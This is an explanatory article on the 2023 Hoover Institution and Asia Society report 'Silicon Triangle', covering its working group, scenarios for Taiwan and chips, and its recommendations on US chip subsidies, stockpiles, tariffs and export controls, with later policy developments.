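# "Silicon Triangle": the 2023 Hoover Institution and Asia Society report on chips, Taiwan and China

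## Who wrote the report, what it covers and how it was received

*Silicon Triangle* is a book-length American policy report on semiconductors (the chips inside almost every electrical device) and the security of Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Its editors are Larry Diamond, who studies democracy at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University; James O. Ellis Jr., a retired US Navy admiral also at Hoover; and Orville Schell, who directs the Center on U.S.-China Relations at the Asia Society, a nonprofit in New York. They launched the book in Washington on 18 July 2023, after an eighteen-month study. It has nine chapters by named authors and a conclusion in which the editors make recommendations to the US government.

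The corners of the triangle are the United States, Taiwan and China. American and Chinese companies both depend on Taiwanese factories, China claims Taiwan as its own territory, and the United States sells Taiwan weapons. The editors asked how the United States can protect itself against a sudden loss of chips without weakening Taiwan. They also asked how the United States and its partners should respond to the chip industry that the Chinese state is paying to build.

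### The working group and the authors

The two institutions convened a working group in autumn 2021. More than two dozen people took part in over a dozen roundtables and review meetings. In August 2022 the group went to Taiwan for its research and, according to the Hoover Institution, met President Tsai Ing-wen, her cabinet and leaders of the chip industry.

The Hoover Institution's *Working Group Participants* lists Charlene Barshefsky, a former US trade representative, and H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor. It also lists people with a stake in the chip industry, which matters because the report's recommendations include tax breaks for chipmakers. H.-S. Philip Wong, a Stanford engineer, was a vice president at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, until 2020 and still advises it as chief scientist. Don Rosenberg had recently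 retired as general counsel of the chip designer Qualcomm. Jimmy Goodrich was a vice president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body.

Everyone took part as an individual, and the editors state that participation does not imply endorsement of all the book's arguments. The signed chapters belong to their authors:

- Mary Kay Magistad, a former China correspondent, describes four possible futures.
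- Wong and Jim Plummer, also a Stanford engineer, explain the technology and the industry.
- Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, covers protection against supply disruptions.
- Rosenberg and the physicist and investor Edlyn V. Levine write on long-term American competitiveness.
- Kharis Templeman and Oriana Skylar Mastro, specialists on Taiwan and on China's military, cover cooperation with Taiwan.
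- The economists David J. Teece and Greg Linden survey other partner countries.
- Matthew Pottinger, a former deputy national security advisor, writes on using chips to deter Beijing.
- Glenn Tiffert, a historian of modern China, explains why China's chip industry has lagged.
- Robert Daly and Matthew Turpin, both specialists on US-China policy, deal with subsidised Chinese competition.

Some participants asked for anonymity, and in one case the reason is public. Ford's chapter carries only his name, but he credits a Chinese-American co-author with an "enormous" contribution. In *Silicon Triangle* (2023), a note on his website, the New Paradigms Forum, Ford explains that the co-author removed his own name from the volume because the Chinese Communist Party might retaliate against his family in China.

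### What chips are and where they come from

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, and one for the newest chips costs up to $20 billion. Engineers call each generation of chipmaking technology a node and name it in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Wong and Plummer explain that the number has become closer to a brand name than a measurement. Intel's 10nm node, for instance, roughly matches TSMC's 7nm. This causes problems for any rule that sets a legal threshold in nanometres.

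Logic chips do the computing and brought in 44 percent of the industry's revenue in 2022. Memory chips store data and brought in 23 percent. The rest came from chips that deal with the physical world, such as sensors, radio components and power controllers.

Leading-edge chips are made at the newest nodes. Mature (or legacy) chips, made at nodes of 28nm and above, are easy to underrate. In 2019, less than 5 percent of the world's chip manufacturing capacity was for nodes below 10nm. A single car uses hundreds or even thousands of chips, many of them mature. Wong and Plummer divide mature chips into older logic chips and specialty chips, such as camera sensors or parts that survive radiation in space, which use older equipment but need their own research. People who say that American weapons run on mature chips usually mean specialty chips.

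No country makes chips alone. American firms lead in chip design and design software. The machines that print circuits on wafers come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips. Fabrication and packaging (putting the finished chip into a protective housing with its connections) are concentrated in Taiwan and South Korea. Much of the testing happens in China and Southeast Asia, and workers in China assemble most of the finished devices.

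Wong and Plummer add the development of the manufacturing process, a stage that policy debates often skip. A process can run to thousands of steps, and much of the knowledge behind it exists only in the heads of the engineers who worked it out. At the launch, Wong compared building fabs in the United States to building a kitchen without having the recipes.

The book's introduction gives the figures its editors repeat most. In *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, Schell, Diamond and Ellis put TSMC's share of leading-edge production at more than 90 percent in 2023 and write that the American share of world chip fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1999 to 12 percent. The 90 percent figure is imprecise because they don't specify which process nodes it covers. They give chips below 16nm as an example of the leading edge, while Wong and Plummer count capacity below 10nm, where Samsung and Intel also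 have commercial fabs.

The United States adopted two policies while the working group was still meeting, and many of the group's recommendations are meant to extend or fix them. In August 2022 President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act (the CHIPS Act), which provided $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing, research and training. Of that, $39 billion is for subsidies to build fabs. Chipmakers can also claim a 25 percent tax credit on factories and equipment.

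In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricted China's access to advanced chips, the machinery for making them and human assistance in making them (Collins and Erickson 2023, *Silicon Hegemon*). The United States imposed these controls before reaching agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sell competing equipment.

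### Four futures for 2032

The working group began with scenario planning, a technique that Shell pioneered. Participants describe several plausible futures, rather than forecasting one, and ask what they would do in each. Lawrence Wilkinson led the exercise. He co-founded the Global Business Network, which made the technique prominent.

The full group proposed more than two hundred forces that could shape the coming decade. A smaller team, meeting over three months in 2022, cut these to forty and then to two. One was whether world trade stays open or splits into blocs. The other was whether the United States and its partners keep the lead in technology or lose it to China. Crossing them gives four futures, which Magistad describes in her chapter:

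| | Trade splits into blocs | Trade stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and its partners lead | "Cold War 2.0": China threatens Taiwan but does not seize it, and TSMC spreads its production over more countries. | "Great-Power Happy Hour": China's economy weakens and its leaders rein in their ambitions. Taiwan prospers with its status unchanged. |
| China leads | "Downward Spiral": China seizes Taiwan, TSMC's workforce scatters, and China makes its own leading-edge chips. | "China Dream": Taiwan joins China by negotiation after an election victory for the Kuomintang, the party more open to Beijing. |

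The team thought the decade would almost certainly start in the left-hand column, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine early in the exercise strengthened that view. Some members judged the China Dream the worst of the four scenarios for American interests, even worse than the Downward Spiral, because a turbulent world would give the United States more chances to win back its lead. Few people in Taipei would probably agree. Magistad points out that many developing countries may care more about peace than about who is in charge.

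The purpose was to find "robust" policies, which help in some futures and do no harm in the rest. More money for engineering education easily fits that definition. A ban on sending advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China is also on the robust list, but it fits less well. In both futures where China leads, it already makes its own leading-edge chips, so a ban would achieve little. It could also do harm, since Magistad's own list of driving forces includes broad Chinese trade retaliation against future export controls.

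The scenarios also cover war only briefly, although the team ranked war or some other disruptive conflict as the most influential force. War is not one of the two axes, and it appears only in the Downward Spiral, in a few sentences about the aftermath. None of the four futures follows a blockade or an invasion closely enough to show which chips would run out and how soon, which anyone designing a stockpile would need to know.

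By the end of the book the editors have more or less settled on one scenario, a world of trade among like-minded countries. In the executive summary they write that "we appear to be moving" towards it, and in the concluding chapter they drop the "appear". Their advice is best read as advice for a world of blocs.

### The recommendations, and who agreed to them

Diamond and colleagues sort their recommendations into five groups:

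- Domestic resilience: some chip production at home, better data on the supply chain, and larger stocks.
- The business environment: lower taxes and faster environmental permits for chip plants, with incentives that outlast the CHIPS Act's five years.
- Technological competitiveness: work visas for foreign science and engineering graduates of American universities, more applied research, and stronger protection of intellectual property.
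- Taiwan's stability: arms sales, joint research, a free-trade deal, and an agreement to stop taxing the same workers twice.
- Dealing with China: export controls run jointly with allies, trade measures against chips sold below cost, and possibly a limit on sales of equipment for making chips at 28nm.

The editors describe themselves as the "final arbiters" of the list of recommendations. Unless they note otherwise, a recommendation has the broad consensus of the group; where it doesn't, they write "some in our working group" or set out the competing views. On industrial policy, for example, some members wanted the government to be more ambitious, while most preferred to lower barriers and leave the rest to the market. All accepted some use of export controls, but some favoured robust controls on critical emerging technologies, while others were willing to use them only sparingly, for instance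 on technology that is difficult to copy.

The executive summary makes these distinctions less clear than the concluding chapter, which shows what the group agreed on. The summary recommends screening outbound investment (government review of American firms' investments abroad) without qualification. In the concluding chapter, only "some" members believe that an agency should have new powers to restrict such investment, and the editors add that the country should be open to the idea if relations get worse. The visa proposal is also broader in the summary, where it covers all foreign graduates in science and engineering. The concluding chapter limits it to those who complete a graduate programme.

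### Reception

The editors set out their main recommendations in a *Foreign Affairs* article published the day before the launch. Diamond told the launch audience that its message was one of mutual gain, in which the United States can make more chips at home while growing closer to Taiwan.

Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator from Alaska and a colonel in the Marine Corps, gave the keynote speech. In the transcript published by the Hoover Institution, he compares Taiwan to West Berlin during the Cold War and calls the study "very important". He also warned that spreading chip production to other countries must not become a reason to abandon Taiwan. But he told the audience that he had read only the executive summary, not the whole book, so his praise is weak evidence for any particular proposal. The trade association's warmest praise came from Goodrich, who had been a member of the working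 group and called the study "a great report".

An Intel representative was more useful. He liked the tax proposals and said they would make it cheaper to build and run a fab in the United States. But he thought chips from American fabs would probably still cost more, and asked what would persuade Apple or Nvidia to buy them. Diamond asked what he would suggest, and he replied that he didn't know the right mix.

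Turpin had just argued that a flood of cheap Chinese chips would take away the revenue that Western firms spend on research. The man from Intel's other, harder question was whether American export controls were already doing the same thing by cutting sales to China. Turpin answered that national security has costs and that companies would have to change their business models. He may be right, but he was conceding that the controls do reduce this revenue, and he gave no estimate of how large the cost might be.

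A majority staff member of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked how Congress should decide whether to tighten or ease the controls when companies complain that the rules go too far and China keeps finding loopholes. Tiffert replied that a fixed threshold becomes more restrictive every year because the rest of the world advances while China is held to the same limit. He and Turpin both expected regular reassessment, but neither named a test for when to stop.

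An Asia Society press release, *New Report* (2023), gave a misleading account of the book. It says the study identifies American dependence on Taiwan as "a considerable strategic and economic risk" and calls for urgent action to reduce it. The executive summary uses almost exactly those words, but about dependence on China. The editors do worry about relying so heavily on one island, and much of their advice on domestic supply follows from that worry. Still, they name Taiwan first among the reliable partners from whom the United States should buy its chips, in a sentence that the same press release quotes.

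The slip matters because of how it might sound in Taiwan. Ellis told the launch audience that media under Beijing's influence were spreading a story there that the Americans want the island's chip industry and will leave once they have it at home.

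## Proposals for securing chip supply inside the United States

In the Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations*, the editors ask Washington to subsidise "a modest amount" of new capacity, mainly in advanced manufacturing and packaging. They do not want to move Taiwan's chip industry to America, and they say the United States can never be entirely self-sufficient and shouldn't try to be.

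In his chapter, Ford compares the idea to an insurance policy. Making some chips in the United States costs more, but those chips would still be available if a blockade, a war or an earthquake cut off supply from Asia. Companies from friendly countries could compete for the subsidies on equal terms with American ones. The editors would judge the spending mainly by how much it reduces the short-term cost of a sudden cutoff.

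Ford excludes ordinary shortages such as the one in 2021, when carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in sales because they had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic and electronics firms had taken the capacity. He writes that even if the United States had made every chip it used, Ford Motor would probably still have had to wait for window-control chips for its pickup trucks.

Ford's second purpose for the policy is to let a future president decide whether to defend Taiwan without worrying about chips. This is harder to achieve, because a modest amount of capacity wouldn't be enough. He cites a 2020 industry study which estimated that a $50 billion subsidy programme would give the United States 14 percent of world chip manufacturing by 2030, compared with 10 percent without it. That share might keep weapons plants and hospitals supplied, but losing Taiwan's output would still be a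 disaster for the wider economy. Neither Ford nor the editors say how many chips a month the minimum would be.

### The cost of Arizona and the two-fab test

TSMC's leaders expected their Arizona fabs to cost about 50 percent more to operate than those in Taiwan. They attributed perhaps half of the difference to a lack of nearby parts suppliers, service firms and experienced workers, who keep machines running and raise the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). This part of the extra cost should shrink as more fabs open nearby, so a small programme would secure chips at a higher cost per chip than a large one. Ford recognises the value of clusters but doesn't draw this conclusion.

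He writes that the CHIPS Act effort will be at risk unless, within five years, it produces at least two fabs that can make commercially viable, leading-class logic chips at competitive yields. Counting from the Act's passage, the deadline is August 2027.

TSMC has one such fab and is close to a second. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that by July 2026 the first was increasing its output of 4nm chips and contributing to profits. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) names Apple as the main customer. This partly answers the Intel representative's question at the launch about who would buy American chips. Customers may be paying more for chips from Arizona, so the profits don't show that the cost gap has closed.

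The second fab was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that TSMC is aiming for volume production of 3nm chips there in the second half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives the third quarter. The programme would therefore pass or fail Ford's test by weeks or months if judged on TSMC's fabs alone.

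Intel could settle the question sooner. In October 2025 the company announced that its newest Arizona fab was operational and would make chips with 18A, its most advanced process. Its finance chief said that month that yields were high enough to supply customers but not yet high enough for normal profit margins. If "competitive" means as good as TSMC's, Intel's yields fell short at the time.

TSMC's investment in the United States now exceeds anything the working group called modest. The company announced a single $12 billion fab in 2020. It broke ground on its fifth on 4 December 2026, and the plan is now worth $265 billion. EconoTimes gives a range of six to more than ten fabs, plus packaging plants and a research centre. The packaging plants matter if domestic production is to serve as insurance, because wafers that must cross the Pacific for packaging would be little help in a blockade.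 TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) describes the latest $100 billion of the commitment, which TSMC announced in July alongside a record quarterly profit.

TSMC's planned investment can't be credited to "Silicon Triangle," and federal grants explain only part of it. The Commerce Department awarded the company up to $6.6 billion, about 2.5 percent of the planned total. Tax credits are worth more, and demand for AI chips and the threat of tariffs probably mattered a good deal too.

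The editors advised against direct government involvement in chip manufacturing, but in August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, paying for it largely with grants that the company had not yet received.

### Why chips are hard to stockpile

The obvious model for a chip reserve is the oil reserve. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. Crude oil can be stored for years, and one barrel can usually replace another.

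Chips are hard to stockpile because there are so many types. Texas Instruments alone makes as many as 18,000, and the whole industry has 200,000 to 300,000 product lines in production at any one time. Ford doubts that a reserve of the fifty most common types would be much use. The most advanced chips are also expensive and lose value quickly, so the government would be paying for outdated technology. Memory chips are easier to store because several suppliers make them to common standards, but this also makes a total loss of supply less likely.

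He also doubts that the government would maintain a reserve. Congress set up a national stockpile of medical equipment for pandemics, but later administrations barely replenished it.

Ford's first alternative is for the military to buy a lifetime supply of chips for each weapon when it buys the weapon. Airlines and aircraft makers already do something similar when a supplier is about to discontinue a part. The Defense Department has begun buying chips this way for some systems, but Ford thinks its plans assume peacetime use. A war would use up missiles far faster, and the military would not have bought the chips needed to replace them.

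Another proposal is a chip exchange, in which a private operator would buy and sell common chips in normal times, using a government-owned inventory worth a few hundred million dollars. In a crisis, defence and critical infrastructure would get whatever was in stock. Regular trading would keep the inventory fresh, whereas chips left in a warehouse would become outdated. But an operator who needs to make money will stock chips that sell well, and those may not be the ones needed for a radar or a power station. Ford and the editors both call only for further study.

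The most developed proposal is a tax credit for private chip stockpiles. Companies that build chips into cars, aircraft, weapons, machinery or electronics would receive a credit of 25 percent on chip inventories above 45 days' supply. In a hypothetical example not taken from the book, a manufacturer that uses $1 million of chips a day and holds 90 days' supply would have $45 million of chips above the threshold and earn a credit of $11.25 million.

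*Silicon Triangle* doesn't specify whether the manufacturer could claim the credit again the next year, though the proposal's effect depends on this. If financing, storing and writing down the extra chips costs 15 percent of their value a year, or $6.75 million, a single credit would cover twenty months of those costs. An annual credit would exceed them by $4.5 million a year for as long as the company held the extra chips. The proposal also doesn't specify whether firms that already hold more than 45 days' stock would be paid for it, or how the tax authorities would measure a day's supply.

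Because the credit is based on the dollar value of a stockpile, it pays most for hoarding expensive chips, but the chip that stops an assembly line is often a cheap one. The credit could also worsen a shortage if it took effect while supply was tight, as Ford says Chinese firms did in 2021 by building up stocks. A credit that covered only listed components and was phased in over several years would avoid much of this. Congress passed a large tax law in July 2025 with several benefits for chipmakers, but it did not include an inventory credit.

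Ford also wants the government to decide before a crisis who would get scarce chips. He puts defence first, followed by civilian needs such as power grids, hospitals and aviation safety. This would cost almost nothing and would help whether or not the other proposals were adopted.

### A statistics agency for chips

To ration chips, the government would need to know who uses which ones, and it mostly lacks that information. Ford compares the situation to energy in the early 1970s, when Washington did not collect proper figures on supply and demand. After the oil embargoes, Congress created the Energy Information Administration, which can compel companies to report and publishes the results in a form that protects commercial secrets. Ford wants an equivalent for chips.

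The power to compel disclosure is important because companies have been reluctant to volunteer data. When the Commerce Department asked chip producers and buyers in September 2021 for data on sales, inventories and their three biggest customers for each product, many were unwelcoming, and the department eventually published only a very general summary. Ford suggests that the government could require export licences for chip materials and equipment, and approve them almost automatically, solely to record where these goods go. He admits that companies would object to the paperwork. Foreign suppliers might also wonder how long the approvals would stay automatic. The editors are more cautious and suggest working with industry to balance the value of the data against its sensitivity.

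Ford writes that the CHIPS Act gave the Commerce Department $2.3 billion for a report on the supply chain, almost twenty times the energy agency's annual budget. That figure looks wrong, because his own breakdown of the Act's $52.7 billion leaves only about $1.2 billion unassigned.

Later evidence supports his diagnosis. The Commerce Department surveyed American companies about mature chips in 2024. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that two-thirds of the products in question contained Chinese chips and that half of the companies did not know where their chips came from. But the survey was a one-off, and Ford was asking for regular statistics.

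### Taxes, permits and visas

Ford and the editors think tax rules have more influence than subsidies on where companies build, because equipment accounts for well over half the cost of a new fab and private investment is many times larger than the grants. They also wanted the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research body created by the CHIPS Act, to be a network of facilities across the country where start-ups could test designs. The federal government has since acted on most of these subjects, though not always as they hoped.

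| Proposal in the report | What Washington did |
|---|---|
| Extend the 25 percent tax credit for chip factories | Congress raised it to 35 percent in July 2025 but kept the deadline, so construction must begin by the end of 2026. |
| Let firms deduct the full cost of equipment at once | Congress made this permanent in the same law. |
| Let firms deduct research spending in the year they spend it | The same law restored this for research inside the United States. |
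| Exempt the first subsidised fabs from long environmental reviews, or speed the reviews up | In October 2024 Congress exempted many of them, including those that began construction by the end of that year. |
| Run the technology centre as a national network | The Commerce Department chose a nonprofit, Natcast, to run the centre, then cancelled the deal in August 2025 and moved to take back $7.4 billion. |
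| Give H-1B work visas, without a cap, to foreign students who finish a graduate degree in science or engineering | In September 2025 President Trump put a $100,000 fee on new applications for workers outside the country, initially for one year. |

Ford overstates the harm environmental reviews would do to American fabs. He argues that the fabs would keep falling further behind because a full review takes four and a half years on average, while a new generation of chips arrives every two. But a single review delays a plant only once, so the gap would keep growing only if every upgrade needed another review. For that problem he points to a good remedy in Oregon, which lets a factory change its equipment freely as long as total emissions stay under a limit. Intel credits this arrangement with saving it hundreds of working days.

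The report makes its visa proposal because international students make up around two-thirds of graduates in chip-related fields at American universities. The new fee works against that proposal, but its effect on these graduates is limited because the government does not charge it when a graduate already in the country switches from a student visa.

### Cheap Chinese chips

A new American fab could also fail because a subsidised competitor undercuts it. Daly and Turpin expect China to do to mature chips what it did to solar panels. State money would pay for too many fabs, prices would collapse, and producers in Taiwan, Japan, Europe and the United States would lose the revenue they need for new equipment and research. Some would close. Chip designers elsewhere would then depend on Chinese fabs, which would give Beijing leverage over carmakers, appliance makers and arms manufacturers. The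 profits would also help China develop advanced chips despite export controls.

The solar comparison is useful but inexact, because solar panels are nearly interchangeable and chips are not. The variety that makes chips hard to stockpile should also slow a takeover, since a carmaker can't switch controllers without redesigning and testing the part. It would also make a takeover harder to reverse. Daly and Turpin acknowledge that the damage is hard to predict and might be limited to a few companies. They still prefer to act early, because firms have gone bankrupt by the time a government can prove harm.

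They propose imposing anti-dumping duties (which offset unfairly low prices) and countervailing duties (which offset subsidies) immediately, and banning Chinese mature chips altogether if that isn't enough. The editors describe a slower route, in which the government could use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers unfair foreign practices, or Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security. Restrictions would be light in the first year, while buyers still needed the imports, and would then tighten on a published timetable so that companies building American fabs could count on protection. Only some of the group supported this, though a majority agreed that it was better to exclude too much than too little.

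The book contains little about retaliation. The editors mention the risk in half a sentence, and Daly and Turpin mainly discuss a complaint to the World Trade Organization, which they dismiss as hypocritical. China retaliated more seriously in October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. Beijing blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia packages in China, and Honda had to stop work at a plant in Mexico. The episode supports Daly and Turpin's warning about dependence. It also shows what a sudden import ban might provoke before anyone has built replacement capacity, which makes the gradual version much safer.

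Daly and Turpin write that dumping would make electronics only "marginally" cheaper for consumers, so stopping it should cost consumers little. That may be right for the chips alone, but manufacturers would also have to redesign products. A duty on loose chips would also miss most of the problem if the chips arrive inside finished goods, and a government would have to tax those goods to reach them. In a 2023 interview for the Hoover Institution, Turpin said that a smartphone contains about 160 chips, some of them decades-old designs.

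American policy under Section 301 now looks fairly similar to the editors' idea, although nothing shows that they inspired it. The Biden administration doubled the existing tariff on Chinese chips to 50 percent from January 2025 and opened an investigation into mature chips. The Trump administration finished the investigation in December 2025 and announced an additional tariff of zero, which would rise in June 2027. It did not name the later rate but promised at least thirty days' notice. The editors' timetable was meant mainly to give investors certainty, and a company can't plan a fab around an unknown tariff.

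Since 15 January 2026, the United States has charged a 25 percent Section 232 tariff on certain advanced computing chips, unless the imports help to build up the American technology supply chain (EY, 2026). Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 almost untouched by the tariff, because chips for American data centres are exempt. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

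A broader tariff may follow. Morgan Lewis' *section 232 investigations prompt trade negotiation* (2026) describes a second phase that would cover more chips and include a programme for offsetting the duty. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay the tariff. Hwang Se-woong (2026) noted for the South Korean site iNews24 that Lutnick had not given a rate, a start date or a list of products.

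The government is also considering a tariff on electronics that contain foreign chips. Siddiqui (2026) warns in *Forget the RAM crisis* that this could raise the price of phones and laptops long before new American fabs open. Bucci (2026) argues in *Trump needs a smarter play on chip tariffs* that broad tariffs would make weapons more expensive and help China. Chinese analysts in Ma's *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, predict higher costs and little new American production. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but Bucci, who generally supports Trump's trade policy, shares their concern about costs.

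The editors wanted to keep out subsidised Chinese chips while buying freely from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A tariff that depends on where a company builds its fabs would fall on those three partners too.

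## Proposals on export controls and chipmaking equipment

A tariff can keep Chinese chips out of the American market, but China can still make them and sell them elsewhere. Pottinger and some other members of the working group wanted to limit how many China could make. They concentrated on chipmaking equipment because so few companies produce it. In the Hoover Institution's *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* (2023), Wong and Plummer count five major suppliers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. Together, the three countries' governments could therefore cut off most of the machines that China's fabs import.

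China's own toolmakers could not have replaced foreign suppliers in 2023. Tiffert writes that China could equip a whole production line by itself only for 90nm chips, which leading companies had introduced about twenty years earlier. Some Chinese etching and heat-treatment machines were good enough for 28nm chips, but a fab needs every type of machine, and China was furthest behind in lithography.

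### What lithography machines can print

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. A simple formula gives the finest pattern it can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens system can collect, and k depends on the engineers' skill but can't go below 0.25.

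The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm. They are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With k at 0.27, the half-pitch is about 39nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5nm and reach a half-pitch of about 13nm. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), from the American technology policy institute ITIF, puts ASML's investment in EUV at €6 billion over 17 years.

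These are real distances, unlike the names of nodes. One DUV exposure is fine enough for most layers of a 28nm chip. For a 7nm chip, the manufacturer can print a layer in two or more passes and place the lines of each pass between those of the last, which reduces the distance from 39nm to about 20nm. Every extra pass takes time and adds a chance of misalignment, so costs rise and yields fall. Still, TSMC made its first 7nm chips this way in 2018. Wong and Plummer note that even 5nm chips can be made without EUV, though not profitably at scale.

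A machine sold for mature chips can also make fairly advanced ones. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, yet in 2022 analysts found 7nm features in a bitcoin-mining chip from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Wong and Plummer doubted this was true 7nm technology because the chip lacked a type of memory that usually takes up half of a processor.

Six weeks after the book's launch, Huawei released a phone that removed most of that doubt. *Chip Race China Gives Huawei Steering Wheel*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains that SMIC had made the phone's main processor, with a built-in 5G modem, after years of American controls meant to keep Huawei out of 5G. The research firm SemiAnalysis concluded in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* that Washington's limits were too loose to stop China's progress.

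### Pottinger's proposals

Pottinger (2023), in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, calls his approach "constrainment". China could keep buying most chips, but the allies would stop it from gaining enough of the market to cut off everyone else's supply. He compares this to letting China buy oil while preventing it from becoming OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. He accepts that export controls usually delay a rival rather than deny it the technology, but considers the delay worthwhile.

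His first recommendation is to raise talks with the Netherlands and Japan to the level of national security advisers. That had largely happened before the book appeared. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, led talks with Dutch and Japanese officials in January 2023, and both countries announced new rules within months. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more capable immersion DUV machines in September. A year later the Dutch extended their rule to two older immersion models. Chinese fabs making mature chips could still get licences.

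Pottinger's more original proposal concerns subsystems, which are the power supplies, vacuum pumps and other parts inside chipmaking machines. The editors report that Chinese companies responded to the October 2022 controls by buying equipment piecemeal and trying to assemble it themselves. NAURA, China's largest toolmaker, had sales of $1.2 billion in 2021. Its suppliers included MKS Instruments and Advanced Energy in the United States, Kyocera and Daihen in Japan, and Comet in Europe. Pottinger argues that each sale made sense for the supplier, but that Chinese policy aimed to learn from these suppliers and then replace them.

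The United States adopted part of this idea in December 2024. BIS added 140 organisations, including NAURA, to its Entity List of foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. It also claimed authority over some foreign-made equipment and parts, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, whose suppliers were the ones the working group had worried about. By then NAURA's sales had reached about $4 billion a year. Earlier controls probably helped, since Chinese fabs that could no longer rely on American machines had good reason to try Chinese ones.

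ChinaTalk's *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo* suggests that Chinese stockpiling may already have made those rules partly obsolete. It compares the American approach to removing pieces of a puzzle one at a time, which gives China time to replace each piece. This supports the editors' view that controls should be multilateral and comprehensive from the start, although a government can rarely get allies to agree on everything at once.

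### Blacklists and enforcement

The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends American blacklists abroad. It bars companies in other countries from selling goods made with American technology to certain Chinese firms. By Pottinger's count, Huawei and 49 other firms were subject to the rule at the end of 2022. The concluding chapter gives the same figure in one paragraph and 21 in another, apparently because the editors mistook the latest additions for the whole list.

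Pottinger and the editors wanted to add China's toolmakers to the list and extend it to listed companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, because a listed company can easily buy through a subsidiary. Some members wanted to apply the strict rule to everyone on the Entity List, which included hundreds of Chinese firms. The editors treat that as a possible later step because it would do more harm to companies in allied countries.

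BIS adopted a version of the affiliates proposal on 29 September 2025, extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. The rule applied to Nexperia, whose Chinese parent was on the list. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia the next day. In November the Trump administration suspended the rule for a year as part of a truce with China.

A blacklist that covers only affiliates would miss unrelated middlemen. In 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made chip inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020. The order had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that denied any link with Huawei. Pottinger expected this kind of evasion and wanted BIS to stop relying on promises about who will use a product and for what, and to assume instead that Beijing will divert a sensitive technology if it can.

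He also wanted the bureau to have more money. At times it reportedly had only two officers checking on exports in China, and identical searches of its database could return different results. This is one of the least disputed proposals in the book, and Congress has largely followed it, raising the bureau's budget from $133 million in 2022 to about $235 million for 2026, an increase of roughly three-quarters before adjusting for inflation.

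### Two models for an allied control body

The working group broadly agreed that the allies needed a better way to coordinate controls, but disagreed on its form. Some members wanted to model it on COCOM, the informal Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. A modern version would start with the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. They would discreetly agree on a goal, such as keeping China from making chips below 16nm, and each would choose its own legal means. A second group would add South Korea, Germany, Israel, Taiwan, Britain and India to these three and study supply chains.

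Other members wanted to replace the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded COCOM in the 1990s. Wassenaar includes Russia, and any member country can veto a decision. The replacement would cover other critical technologies as well as chips and would admit Israel and Taiwan, which belonged to neither COCOM nor Wassenaar.

The smaller group is more practical for lithography, where very few governments need to agree. It suits subsystems less well. Comet, for example, is a Swiss supplier, and Switzerland is in neither of the proposed groups. A larger group could cover more suppliers but would take longer to reach decisions.

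Pottinger draws on a history of COCOM that found it relatively successful at first and dependent on the quality of American leadership. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in a national security journal, is much less favourable. It argues that control lists grow over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. This is a serious problem for a group that mostly advises adding items to the lists. A small body could keep its list from growing by removing an old item whenever it added a new one, but nobody in the book proposes this.

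Governments have created neither body. In September 2024 BIS took a step towards the COCOM model when it introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking tools, and waived the licence requirement for exports to countries with matching rules.

### The 28nm proposal

The October 2022 rules restricted equipment for making logic chips at about 16nm and below. The book's most disputed proposal would raise that threshold to 28nm and stop China from getting the DUV machines used to make such chips and the skilled labour needed to keep them running.

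Support for the restriction seems to vary across the book. Pottinger recommends it in his own name. In the conclusion published by the Hoover Institution, the editors call it "controversial" and attribute it to "some in our working group". The executive summary omits that attribution, as it does for investment screening, and says the United States "should consider" the restriction.

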